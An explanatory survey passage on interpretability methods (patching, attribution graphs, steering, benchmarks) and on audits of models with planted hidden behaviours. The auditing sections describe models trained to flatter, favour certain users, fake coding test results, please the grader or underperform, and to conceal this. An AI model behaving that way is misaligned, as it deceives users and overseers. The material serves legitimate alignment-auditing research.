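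Suppose a researcher runs the network on an input of 1 and patches in activity from an input of 5. Copying the third unit changes (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5, as it should. The researcher could instead patch the diagonal direction, along which the first two units rise together. The diagonal part of (5, 0) is (2.5, 2.5), and the off-diagonal part of (1, 0) is (0.5, −0.5). Adding them gives (3, 2), so the three units become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This patch also gives the correct output, although the network never sends information through either of the first two units. It works because the difference in the first unit moves the second to 2, a value it never takes in normal use.

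The same thing happened in GPT-2. When Makelov and colleagues removed from their direction the component that later parts of the network cannot read, its effect fell from 46.7 to 13.5 per cent. They then searched the running total after layer 8 and found a direction with an effect of 140.7 per cent, enough to make the model prefer the wrong name on average. The same correction reduced that effect only to 127.5 per cent. Further experiments supported the view that this second direction really carries the signal. Patching can therefore find real mechanisms, but the size of the effect is not enough to tell them from false ones.

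One objection is that the choice of units is arbitrary. Makelov and colleagues show that changing the axes in the toy network makes the diagonal direction the real route and the other two units the idle pair. They answer that in GPT-2 such a change would have to mix the activations of different components. It would also imply that nearly every feed-forward layer between two communicating heads carries the message, which they find implausible.

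Earlier researchers were puzzled that changing a layer's weights could alter a fact in a network even when other tests suggested that the layer did not store it. Makelov and colleagues show that such an edit can open an idle route in the same way. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where the fact was stored.

### Attribution graphs

Building the name circuit took a lot of manual work, and it describes one task in a small model. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out a method for tracing many steps at once in a much larger model. A companion paper applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic was selling at the time.

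Ameisen and colleagues start by replacing the network's feed-forward layers with a more readable substitute. Like a sparse autoencoder, it consists of features, but researchers train it to imitate what the layers compute instead of rebuilding a list of activations. On its own it is a rough copy. The best version for an 18-layer test model predicted the same next word as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test left out easy cases by using only prompts where the original had predicted the next word correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence.

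For any one prompt, the researchers then add a correction wherever the substitute falls short. They also fix the attention heads' choices about which words to attend to at the values they had in the original. Within this corrected copy, the influence of one feature on another is

influence = activity of the source × weight of the connection

If a feature for Texas has an activity of 2 and its connection to a feature for saying "Austin" has a weight of 0.5 (invented numbers), it adds 1 to the second feature's input. A feature's total input is the sum of such influences. An attribution graph shows the features as points and the influences as arrows. Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph, typically to a tenth of its points, which reduces the behaviour it explains by about 20 per cent.

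The corrected copy gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt only because the corrections force it to, so the match is no evidence that the copy works the same way inside. The graph also doesn't explain why the heads attended to certain words.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". It answered "Austin". The model could have memorised a similar sentence, or worked out the state and then its capital. In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also contained a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model seemed to use both methods.

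The researchers tested the two-step account on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened while the features for saying a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This substitution is a more demanding test than suppression alone, because suppressing the Texas features could have damaged the answer in many ways, whereas the account predicted one particular wrong answer.

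Some of the other checks are weaker than they look. Lindsey and colleagues hold the features they change at fixed values up to a chosen layer, so certain effects before that layer must agree with the graph. They acknowledge this and rely mostly on changes in the model's answers. They also chose their groups of features before they saw the results of the interventions.

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is their own judgement, not the result of a test with a fixed pass mark, so it cannot be compared with the success rates of drug trials. They add that the published cases are a biased selection of successes, and that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

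Other researchers soon took up the method, especially after Anthropic released its software in May 2025 with *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*. *CLT-Forge* (2026) added a library for training the substitute layers. In 2026 researchers extended the graphs to new kinds of network:

- *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) traced a Google model that handles images as well as text, with human experts deriving the final circuit from each graph.
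- *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used similar graphs to study whether Alibaba's Qwen-3 models plan ahead. Anthropic had seen signs of this in Claude, which often chose a rhyme before writing the line that led up to it.
- *DifFRACT* (2026) applied the method to an image generator. Such a model builds a picture in many small steps, and each graph explains one feature at one position and one step, not the whole picture.

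*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) used the graphs differently, to study models that answer questions from supplied documents. The graphs of correct answers tended to be deeper and better connected than those of answers unfaithful to the documents, and the paper proposes a classifier that detects bad answers from the shape of the graph. Such a classifier would use the graph as doctors use a blood marker, and it could be useful even if the individual arrows were wrong.

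The graphs are also becoming somewhat more complete. *Cross-Layer TopK* (November 2026) tested a new design for the substitute layers on 100 prompts. The design's replacement score, roughly the share of traced influence that passes through features rather than corrections, was 0.617, compared with 0.577 for a version of the same size with features selected layer by layer. More than a third of the influence therefore still went through corrections, which nobody can interpret.

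### Steering as a dose

To steer a network, researchers first need a direction. A common method uses pairs of answers to the same question, one that shows a certain behaviour and one that doesn't. The direction, s, is the average difference between the activations for the two:

s = average of (activations with the behaviour − activations without it)

The researchers steer the network by adding a vector s, multiplied by λ, to its activations while it runs. The number λ works like a dose, and a negative value pushes the activations in the opposite direction.

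Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested steering on Llama 2, a language model from Meta, using 36 sets of questions about different behaviours. Steering worked on average with all seven ways of writing the training prompts, but on about a third of the test questions it moved the model away from the intended answer. That share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent, depending on the behaviour. These figures count even small shifts in the score, so the answer itself did not always change.

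Drugs can have reversed effects too, as when sedatives such as diazepam make a small minority of patients agitated. A drug trial usually cannot count such cases exactly, but Braun and colleagues could count the reversed effects of steering because they ran every question both with and without it.

Braun and colleagues also found that steering is reliable when the differences between paired answers all point in much the same direction, because their average is then a good summary. If they point in many directions, the average represents few of them. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), which develops the same work, concludes that a single straight direction is often too simple a description of how the network represents a behaviour. Unreliable steering is thus evidence against the hypothesis that the behaviour corresponds to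 one direction. Braun and colleagues tested only one model, with multiple-choice questions.

Directions made with different prompts for the same behaviour were sometimes almost perpendicular, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but still worked about equally well. It is therefore hard to argue that any one of them is the network's own representation of the behaviour.

A drug's effect usually levels off at high doses because the drug already occupies most of its target. Adding a direction to a network's activations has no such ceiling. Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, varied the dose of a direction meant to make four language models reason for longer or shorter. Up to a point, larger doses gave longer answers. In Qwen2.5-7B, the typical answer grew from 203 to 258 tokens (words or pieces of words) as the dose rose from 0 to 40. Beyond that range, the models ran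 on until they reached the length limit or failed. Doses in the opposite direction shortened answers by at most 12 to 30 per cent, depending on the model, before the models abruptly produced nothing.

The usable doses differed so much between models that a dose suited to one would be useless or ruinous in another. This is partly because some models have much larger activations, so perhaps doses should be scaled to activation size, as doctors scale some drugs to body weight. The last column below shows each model's largest usable dose divided by the typical size of its activations.

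| Model | Doses with few failures | Typical size of activations | Largest dose as a share of that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −40 to +40 | 267 | 15% |
| Gemma-2-9B | −200 to +200 | 403 | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −6 to +8 | 9.4 | 85% |
| Mistral-7B | −4 to +4 | 10.4 | 38% |

Scaling reduces the differences from fiftyfold to about sixfold, so engineers still have to find the safe range for each model by experiment.

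Steering also has side effects. Bhandari and Wade steered three of the models towards positive or negative sentiment and tested them on school mathematics problems. In most runs they used the dose that produced half the largest effect, which is close to how pharmacologists define the ED50. Accuracy fell by 2 to 5 percentage points. This is a favourable estimate, because their procedure switched to a dose with a weaker effect whenever the loss in accuracy reached 10 points.

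The researchers nearly missed the damage because their original test, a multiple-choice exam, gave flat results at every dose. The model answered each question in a single step, so steering acted on it only once, whereas in a long calculation it acts at every word. When they steered at every position in the exam text, accuracy dropped from 0.80 to 0.36. A drug trial can miss harm in the same way if it measures an outcome that the drug's side effects don't affect.

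A steering direction found in one network may not work in another. McCann trained several copies of the same model from different random starting weights and found that steering directions from one copy had reversed effects in another. A single rotation of the activations, fitted on one batch of text, made the directions work again. McCann's explanation is that each copy uses the same internal layout, rotated by a random angle. But a random rotation should make most directions useless in the other copy, not reliably reverse them, so the finding, which comes from small models, needs to be replicated. If it holds, a steering direction is specific to one network, whereas amitriptyline blocks the same pump in everyone.

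### From "this part matters" to "this part does X"

Removing either the fuel pump or the ignition key keeps a car from running, so that result alone doesn't show what either part does. Hu and colleagues distinguish a part's causal relevance (changing it changes the behaviour) from its causal role (the operation it performs). They say that to establish a role, researchers should name the operation in advance and predict where its effects will appear, which later activations will change, and which will stay the same.

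In the name circuit, the heads that detect the repeated name could be signalling to the rest of the circuit either which name to ignore or which position to ignore. Ablating the heads cannot show which, because losing either signal would hurt the model. Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' output with their output from sentences in which the repeated name's position had changed. This reduced the model's preference for the right name by at least 88 per cent of the reduction caused by disrupting the later heads that depend on the signal. Changing the names but keeping the positions caused less than 8 per cent of that reduction, so the signal is mostly about position.

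This distinction is one of Hu and colleagues' five principles for turning observations into claims about a mechanism. Before applying it, researchers should leave open whether to study neurons, features, circuits or something larger, and they should check that the network uses the information they have found. Once they know what the parts do, they should work out how the parts depend on one another, and then which aspects of the account hold in other tasks and networks. A further principle underlying all of these is that results depend on how one measures, as the choice between zeros and averages in an ablation shows.

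Single ablations are a particularly poor way to learn how parts depend on one another. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that had to remember which movement to make. Each half of the brain contains a region whose activity predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one region, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced both, their activity did not recover before the mouse had to move. Each region can therefore hold the plan and restore it in the other. The name movers and their backups also need to be removed together, because removing either group alone makes it seem dispensable.

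Every such conclusion also depends on assumptions. *Position*, by Zezheng Lin and Fengming Liu, lists three for activation patching: the parts under study include every route that matters, the patch does not activate a route that is normally inactive, and the score measures the behaviour of interest. Self-repair is a reason to doubt the first, and the illusion that Makelov and colleagues found is a case where the second fails. Lin and Liu want researchers who make causal claims to list such assumptions in a separate section of the paper, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if it were false.

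Besides the ten papers described earlier, Lin and Liu had two people classify 30 interpretability papers. None appeared to have a section devoted to these assumptions. On a strict reading, 19 of the 30 offered a good test score as support for a causal claim without stating what else had to be true, and on a looser reading 26 did. On the strict reading, 2 of the 7 papers on patching did this, compared with all 6 papers on sparse autoencoders. Lin and Liu suggest that published accounts of how patching fails have made its users more careful.

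The audit is weaker evidence than the figure of 0 out of 30 suggests. Lin and Liu hand-picked the papers, so the counts cannot be generalised to the field. The two readers worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, and an abstract seldom shows whether a paper has a section on assumptions. One person searched the main text, and only for the ten papers. The readers agreed on how far a paper disclosed its assumptions only 57 per cent of the time, not much better than chance. Lin and Liu take this as a sign that the papers are unclear, but their categories may be unclear too.

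The audit also gives more credit for labels than for tests. It records no test that could have refuted Wang and colleagues' claim, although they searched for heads whose removal would expose gaps in their circuit and published the gaps they found. Lin and Liu acknowledge that a required section could easily become a formality. But even a short statement can be informative, as amitriptyline's label is when it separates what pharmacologists know from what some of them believe.

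## Tests on networks whose hidden behaviour is known in advance

Researchers can use interventions to test a circuit they propose in GPT-2, but they have no known correct answer to compare it with. Some researchers therefore train a particular behaviour into a network, give the network to investigators who don't know what the behaviour is, and check the investigators' hypotheses against that behaviour. They call such a network a model organism, a term from biology for a species, such as the mouse, that is studied to learn about others.

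Pharmacologists can rarely run a test like this on a whole patient. They can breed mice with a known change in one gene, but they cannot create a patient whose depression has a known cause and ask colleagues to find it.

### An investigator with ten guesses

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. One version flatters every user, one subtly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy, and one gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally.

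The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which a fictional model, PRISM-4, had behaved that way. When they told a model in the second group that it was PRISM-4, it behaved as the documents described.

Many of these models revealed their hidden behaviour when asked about it, which would have made the test too easy. The researchers therefore trained them to conceal it, using one of two methods. The milder method showed the model examples of answers that revealed nothing, and the stricter one also marked revealing answers as bad. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them gave 56 models.

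The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end it submitted ten guesses, and a further language model judged whether any described the planted behaviour. Each tool had 16 runs on each model, 896 in all. Ten guesses is generous, since a pharmacologist who named ten possible targets for a drug and was right about one would not have explained the drug.

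| What the investigator had | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Chat plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat plus transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat plus prefilling, with varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Chat plus sampling of user messages, with varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Chat plus text completion, with varied prompts | 58.0% |

The three best tools all work without examining the network's internals. Prefilling forces the model to begin its answer with chosen words, user sampling makes it write the user's next message, and text completion makes it continue raw text outside the chat format. In each case a second language model writes many different prompts, and the investigator sees all the results.

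Text completion did best on the models trained on documents, succeeding in 86.6 per cent of runs after the milder concealment training and 82.6 per cent after the stricter kind. Since the four groups of models are the same size, its success rate on the models trained on conversations must have been about 31 per cent. The difference makes sense, because the document-trained models had practised continuing documents.

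Five tools used the network's activations: a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle, two kinds of steering and the logit lens, which converts activations from a middle layer directly into words. They helped mainly on document-trained models with the milder concealment, raising the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On conversation-trained models with the same concealment, success stayed at about 34 per cent. After the stricter concealment training, investigators with these tools did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than those who could only chat. No tool of any kind beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points on the hardest group, the conversation-trained models with the stricter concealment.

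### Why good tools did not always help

Some tools produced relevant evidence that the investigator failed to use. When the investigator had ordinary text completion but no second model to write prompts, it never tried text completion in two thirds of runs. When it had prefilling, it often made the target begin its reply with words the target would probably have chosen anyway. Without the second model, the three best tools did about as well as plain chat.

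Other tools distracted the investigator. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator pursued these false leads. When the investigator read Petri's summaries, it questioned the target only about a third as often as in plain-chat runs. In half of the runs with summaries, its questions were about ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation.

An investigator with good evidence can still fail to form the right hypothesis. One model with a planted behaviour cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, which was a strong clue, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. The investigator did better with a model whose planted behaviour was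 scepticism about AI regulation, exposing it in 1 of 16 runs with plain chat, 8 with the sparse autoencoder, which showed features for AI governance and criticism of government, and 14 with the activation oracle.

Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable investigators may use the tools better. The success rates therefore depend on both the tool and its user, and a low rate does not prove that the answer is missing from the network's activations.

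### Human teams and the advantages of designers

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, pleasing the automated grader that scores a model's answers during training, and then trained it to conceal this. Four teams of people who did not know the objective investigated the model, and three found it. According to *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026), sparse autoencoders were one of several techniques in this exercise, and teams identified the objective by inspecting active features.

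One model and four teams are too few to give a success rate, and the same people cannot play again once they know the answer. Later researchers therefore replaced the teams with AI investigators, starting with the same model. In another game in 2025, chat access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

Designers have the training data and earlier versions of the network, which an outsider who can only chat lacks. *AuditBench* gives indirect evidence of how useful the data are, since its best tools worked partly by making models reproduce text like their training data. The clearest case is the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers, whose training conversations a designer could have read. Plain chat rarely exposed the favouritism, and none of the tools that use activations helped. When the investigator made the model write users' messages, it invented users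 who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different laboratories and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 runs out of 16, depending on how the researchers had planted it.

But half of those 6,000 conversations showed the behaviour. A commercial model trains on far more text than anyone can read, and the examples that cause an unplanned behaviour may be few and scattered, or look harmless.

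If researchers have an earlier version of a network, they can subtract its activations from the later version's and study only what training changed. Szablewski and colleagues found that activation oracles and the logit lens, where they worked, worked better on such differences than on a single network. They warn that many commercial models have no natural reference version. A company that keeps its old versions could use one as the reference, although a long stage of training changes many things at once.

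Neither advantage has a close equivalent in pharmacology. A chemist's complete record of how amitriptyline was synthesised says nothing about why it lifts depression.

### When the network gives its own reasons

An interpretability tool can appear successful when asking the model would have worked as well. To control for this, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to follow hidden rules, with some copies also trained to give their true reasons, some to give false ones and some to give none. Each copy answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether to buy a car described by ten facts, using a rule that depended on one to four of those facts.

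An AI investigator saw ten of the network's decisions, usually with one extra source of information, and wrote a rule. Another model used this rule to predict the remaining decisions. The table shows the percentage it predicted correctly.

| Information beyond the ten decisions | True reasons | No reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| What the model wrote when prompted for a reason | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
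| Best slope-based tool | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |

Asking the model was the best method when it gave true reasons and slightly harmful when it gave false ones. The slope-based tool, which estimates how strongly each fact influences the answer, added about 4 to 6 points regardless of what the model had learned to say. Circuit tracing, the logit lens and the sparse autoencoder gave no reliable benefit.

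Zhong and colleagues traced the difference to what each tool's scores reflected. For the best slope-based tool, whether a fact belonged to the hidden rule accounted for about 56 per cent of the variation in scores. For the logit lens, it accounted for 2 per cent, while the identity of the fact (the car's colour, for example) accounted for 47 per cent. The logit lens was showing which facts were in the model's input rather than which ones it used to reach its output.

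The study also tested a simple program that used no information from inside the network. It predicted by a vote among rules that had the right general form and fitted the ten decisions. Its predictions were 76 to 79 per cent correct, within about 3 percentage points of the best tool in every condition. Knowing the general form of the rule therefore helped prediction nearly as much as the best tool for looking inside the network, but investigators of an ordinary network don't have that knowledge.

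### Circuits with an answer key

Researchers can also plant a mechanism in a network, so that they know how the network produces its behaviour. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) began with short programs, such as one that calculates what fraction of the letters so far are x. Software called Tracr converts such a program into a network in which the job of every part is known, but most of the network's weights are zero, unlike a trained network's.

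Gupta and colleagues therefore trained new networks to match the converted ones part by part. During training they copied activations from one input's run into another's in both networks, and penalised the new network if its output differed from the converted network's. They added a second penalty if changing a part outside the intended circuit altered the output. Without it, parts outside the circuit contributed to the output. This training produced 86 small networks with known circuits. The intended circuits may still not fully describe how these networks work, because zeroing parts outside them had some effect.

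To score a method for finding circuits, researchers use it to rank all the network's connections by importance. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen connection from the true circuit ranks above a randomly chosen connection outside it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. On 16 of these networks, Gupta and colleagues found that a method based on interventions clearly beat one that learns which parts of the network it can switch off. An earlier comparison, which used circuits that people had worked out by hand, had not found a clear difference between the two.

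*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of score on a network with a known circuit for choosing between two names. The best method scored 0.81 and random rankings averaged 0.44. Patching every connection exactly scored only 0.28, though one might expect it to do best. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it scored low because they used too few examples, as the method is slow, and because testing connections one at a time misses their joint effects.

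On GPT-2, where the true circuits are unknown, they measured how closely the circuits each method found reproduced the whole model's behaviour, and exact patching did best. The two results come from different networks, but they suggest that a method can find circuits that fit the behaviour well without being good at finding the true circuit.

The rest of the benchmark also uses ordinarily trained models and tests particular hypotheses about them. One hypothesis is that a model adds two-digit numbers by carrying the one. If so, copying the "carry" signal from 30 + 47, which needs no carry, into 17 + 25 should change the answer from 42 to 32. On Llama 3.1, even with the best method and layer, the model's answer matched such predictions only 65 per cent of the time, so the hypothesis is at best partly right or the methods did not isolate the signal. Sparse autoencoder features were no better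 than plain neurons for locating such signals. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants to a later competition on the same benchmark improved on several of these results by combining methods and by allowing for signals that do not lie along straight directions.

### AI agents as explainers of circuits

Finding a circuit does not explain what its parts do. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) had AI agents explain the 163 parts of 84 *InterpBench* circuits. The agent examined each part's activations, proposed a role, wrote and ran code to test the proposal, and tried again if the test refuted it. It then sorted the part into one of five categories and described the whole circuit's task.

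The best agent chose the right category for 79 per cent of parts, compared with 44 per cent for always choosing the most common category. The best score for describing the whole task was 83 per cent. Written descriptions of single parts scored lower, at 0.59 out of 1 at best.

The agents were better at forming hypotheses than at testing them. In a sample that people checked, the hypotheses of the three strongest models almost always followed from what they had observed. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 planned the soundest tests, but only 52 per cent of its attempts to run code worked, compared with 93 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which planned weaker tests. Skipping the tests lowered the three strongest models' scores for describing the task by between 3 and 14 points, so most of their correct answers did not depend on testing.

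A correct description of what a network does is poor evidence that the investigator knows how the network does it. When Claude Code, a general coding agent, chose its own method on 31 circuits, it described the task correctly as often as the structured agent did, but it intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In four others, it worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the network.

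Khan and colleagues also had the models describe a ten-part circuit that Llama-3-8B, an ordinarily trained model, uses to add three numbers. Human judges rated eight of Claude Sonnet 4.6's descriptions correct and two partly correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had described the tasks best on the artificial circuits, got seven of the ten wrong, often because it mistook parts that only correlated with the answer for causes of it. The researchers worked out the reference answers with their own interventions, so the descriptions were compared with expert opinion rather than a known truth.

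### The microprocessor

A more famous test came from neuroscience. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied the field's standard methods to a simulation of the chip in an early Atari games console. Engineers understand this chip at every level, from its 3,510 transistors to the units that fetch instructions and do arithmetic. The study treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours, and recorded every transistor while each game started up.

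"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" first tests the effect of removing one transistor at a time. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 mattered to some games but not others. None of these transistors is specific to a game, though a careless researcher might conclude that some exist only to run Donkey Kong. Each does a small job, such as part of an addition, that some games happen to need while starting up.

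Some transistors switched on more or less often depending on the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, much as cells in the visual system respond to light. None of the five that the researchers examined was directly related to brightness. A method for inferring how regions of the chip influence each other found some real connections but missed the obvious influence of the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations, on the chip's other registers. Another method summarised the activity of all the transistors in six patterns, some of which closely followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real and important, but knowing only about them would not be enough for a student to understand how the chip runs a program.

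Interpretability researchers use methods closely related to all of these. Removing transistors is ablation, and matching transistors to brightness resembles naming a neuron after the inputs that activate it. Jonas and Kording had complete, noiseless data, as network designers do, but it was not enough to explain how the chip worked.

They also thought that removing transistors would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Patching between two matched sentences is similar, because everything the sentences share cancels out. The chip experiment is mainly a warning against ablating parts during a broad task and naming each part after whatever stops working.

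### How far planted behaviours resemble unplanned ones

Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a microprocessor is not a brain. Similarly, a network with a planted behaviour may not be much like one that picked up a behaviour by accident. Planting a behaviour usually involves brief training on a narrow subject. Sheshadri and colleagues note that this changes a small, readable part of the network, which may make planted behaviours easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely.

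Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the method of training a quirk into a model affects how easily it can be detected. They gave small models one of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever the conversation turned to the military. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that nearly all versions of a given quirk showed it about equally often. Four interpretability techniques still found the same quirk easily in some versions and hardly at all in others. The ranking of the training methods by how easily their quirks were detected changed from quirk to quirk and sometimes with the underlying model.

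The most realistic of the seven methods mixed the quirk into the data from the model's original training. Models trained this way were usually among the hardest to read with activation oracles and steering. Quirks were even harder to find when a model had learned them by imitating another quirky model's answers. Activation oracles detected 16.3 per cent of these, against 41.1 per cent of quirks trained in directly. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that artificial training texts have an unnatural style that leaves a trace, whereas the imitating models were trained only on ordinary-looking answers. The models were small and the quirks trivial, so the figures may not hold for a large model that conceals something serious.

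Planting a hidden behaviour can also damage a network. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 80 of the *Pando* models and found that their chat quality had fallen to 86 per cent of the original model's. Retraining them by a gentler method restored much of their ability, and the logit lens became better at revealing the rule in the models that recovered most. The damage may therefore explain some of the logit lens's poor results in *Pando*.

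However, damage and realism do not consistently make detection easier or harder. Wang, Bau and Wallace planted biases in a model that answers medical questions, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients or diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women. Among the models with the racial bias, those that kept more of their medical accuracy revealed more about the bias, but among the models with the gender bias, those that kept more of their chat quality revealed less. These are correlations, and they give no simple rule for predicting how a tool will do on real behaviours from its score on planted ones.

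Pharmacologists have a similar problem with animals in which they have induced an illness, but they can later test the drug in patients who fell ill naturally. When nobody planted a behaviour in a network, investigators have no known answer to check a hypothesis against, so they have to judge it by how well it predicts what the network will do.

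## Whether a hypothesis predicts behaviour on new inputs

Correct predictions about familiar inputs are weak support for a hypothesis, because wrong hypotheses can make them too. Anyone who has watched a network label thousands of photographs correctly can predict that it will label the next similar one correctly, without knowing how it does so. Rival hypotheses often make different predictions only when conditions change, and nobody has results from those new conditions to build a hypothesis on. Predicting behaviour outside the tested conditions is therefore the hardest of the five standards to meet.

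A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs engineers use to train or test a network and the inputs it later receives. Suppose a network learns to spot pneumonia on chest X-rays from one hospital. Staff there use a portable scanner for patients who are too ill to walk, and these patients have pneumonia more often, so the network can score well by recognising images from that scanner. Testing on held-out X-rays from the same hospital will not reveal the shortcut, because it works on them too. At a second hospital, where staff use the portable scanner for everyone on the ward, the network will report pneumonia in healthy lungs.

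Lee and colleagues describe a similar shortcut in language. Some networks that learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another could give the right verdict after seeing only one of the two.

Explanations of networks can fail in the same way. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) warns that researchers who check an explanation only on the kind of data that produced it may wrongly believe they understand the network. It recommends testing on data changed in controlled ways, so that the supposed mechanism still works but the competing shortcuts fail. Portable scans of healthy people would provide such a test for the X-ray network.

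### Counting brackets or nesting them

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small networks to say whether a string of brackets was valid. Two rules fitted all the training examples equally well. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. If o(j) and c(j) are the numbers of opening and closing brackets in the first j positions of a string of length n, then

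counting: o(n) = c(n)

nesting: o(n) = c(n), and o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j

Every training string satisfied both rules or neither. The string)( satisfies only one of them:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | ( | ) | ) | ( |
| Opening brackets so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Closing brackets so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so the counting rule accepts it. The first three characters contain two closing brackets and only one opening bracket, so the nesting rule rejects it.

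Li and colleagues tested the 270 trained networks on 1,000 strings of this kind, all of which the nesting rule rejects and the counting rule accepts. Every network had reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on familiar strings. On the new strings, 66 networks accepted everything and 28 rejected at least 90 per cent. Another 18, all with a single layer, accepted a string if it began with an opening bracket. They could not have relied on this rule for familiar strings, because it gets half of the invalid ones wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that it was left over from early training and that later training suppressed it only on familiar strings.

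Changing only a network's random starting weights, or the order of its training examples, sometimes changed the share of new strings it rejected by more than 90 percentage points. The networks' scores on familiar strings did not reflect this difference.

Li and colleagues then tried to predict each network's rule from its activity on familiar strings alone. At the end of a string, where a network gives its answer, each attention head spreads its attention over the earlier brackets. In some networks, a head separated the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones, such as position 3 above, from all the others by giving every position in one group more attention than any position in the other. They called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80 per cent of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position, and they expected a network with such a head to follow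 the nesting rule.

Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with a hierarchical head rejected more than half of the new strings. Only 68 per cent of the networks that did so had such a head, so its absence was a poor predictor of how a network would treat the strings. The 96 per cent is also weaker evidence than it looks, because few two-layer networks tended towards counting in the first place.

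It is fairer to test the predictor on networks that were not used to set it up. Each score below is the chance that a randomly chosen nesting network ranks above a randomly chosen network of another kind, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The training settings are the number of layers, the number of heads per layer and the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

| Basis of the prediction | New networks, familiar settings | New networks, unfamiliar settings |
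|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head present | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five simple statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Designers who had already seen what a training recipe produced could predict the network's rule better from the recipe than from the network's internal activity. When the recipe was new, it was almost useless for prediction, but the internal activity still helped. This supports Scherer's supposition that designers can form hypotheses about how a system turned out, but only when they have trained similar systems before.

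### Signs that work against what they predict

To check whether the heads also caused the behaviour they predicted, Li and colleagues made every head spread its attention evenly, a form of ablation that removes the attention pattern, and tested the networks again. The results depended on the type of head. A violation-detecting head always attends more to the positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones. A sign-matching head does so only if closing brackets also outnumber opening ones at the end of the string, and otherwise attends more to the remaining positions.

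Without their attention patterns, networks with violation-detecting heads accepted more of the badly nested strings, which suggests the heads had been helping. Networks with sign-matching heads rejected more of them, so those heads had been working against the nesting rule. Yet the presence of sign-matching heads predicted the rule about as well as the presence of violation-detecting heads did. One likely reason sign-matching heads hurt is that every new string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so these heads attend away from the positions that show the bad nesting. Li and colleagues suggest that the heads are by-products of learning to nest, or that they malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

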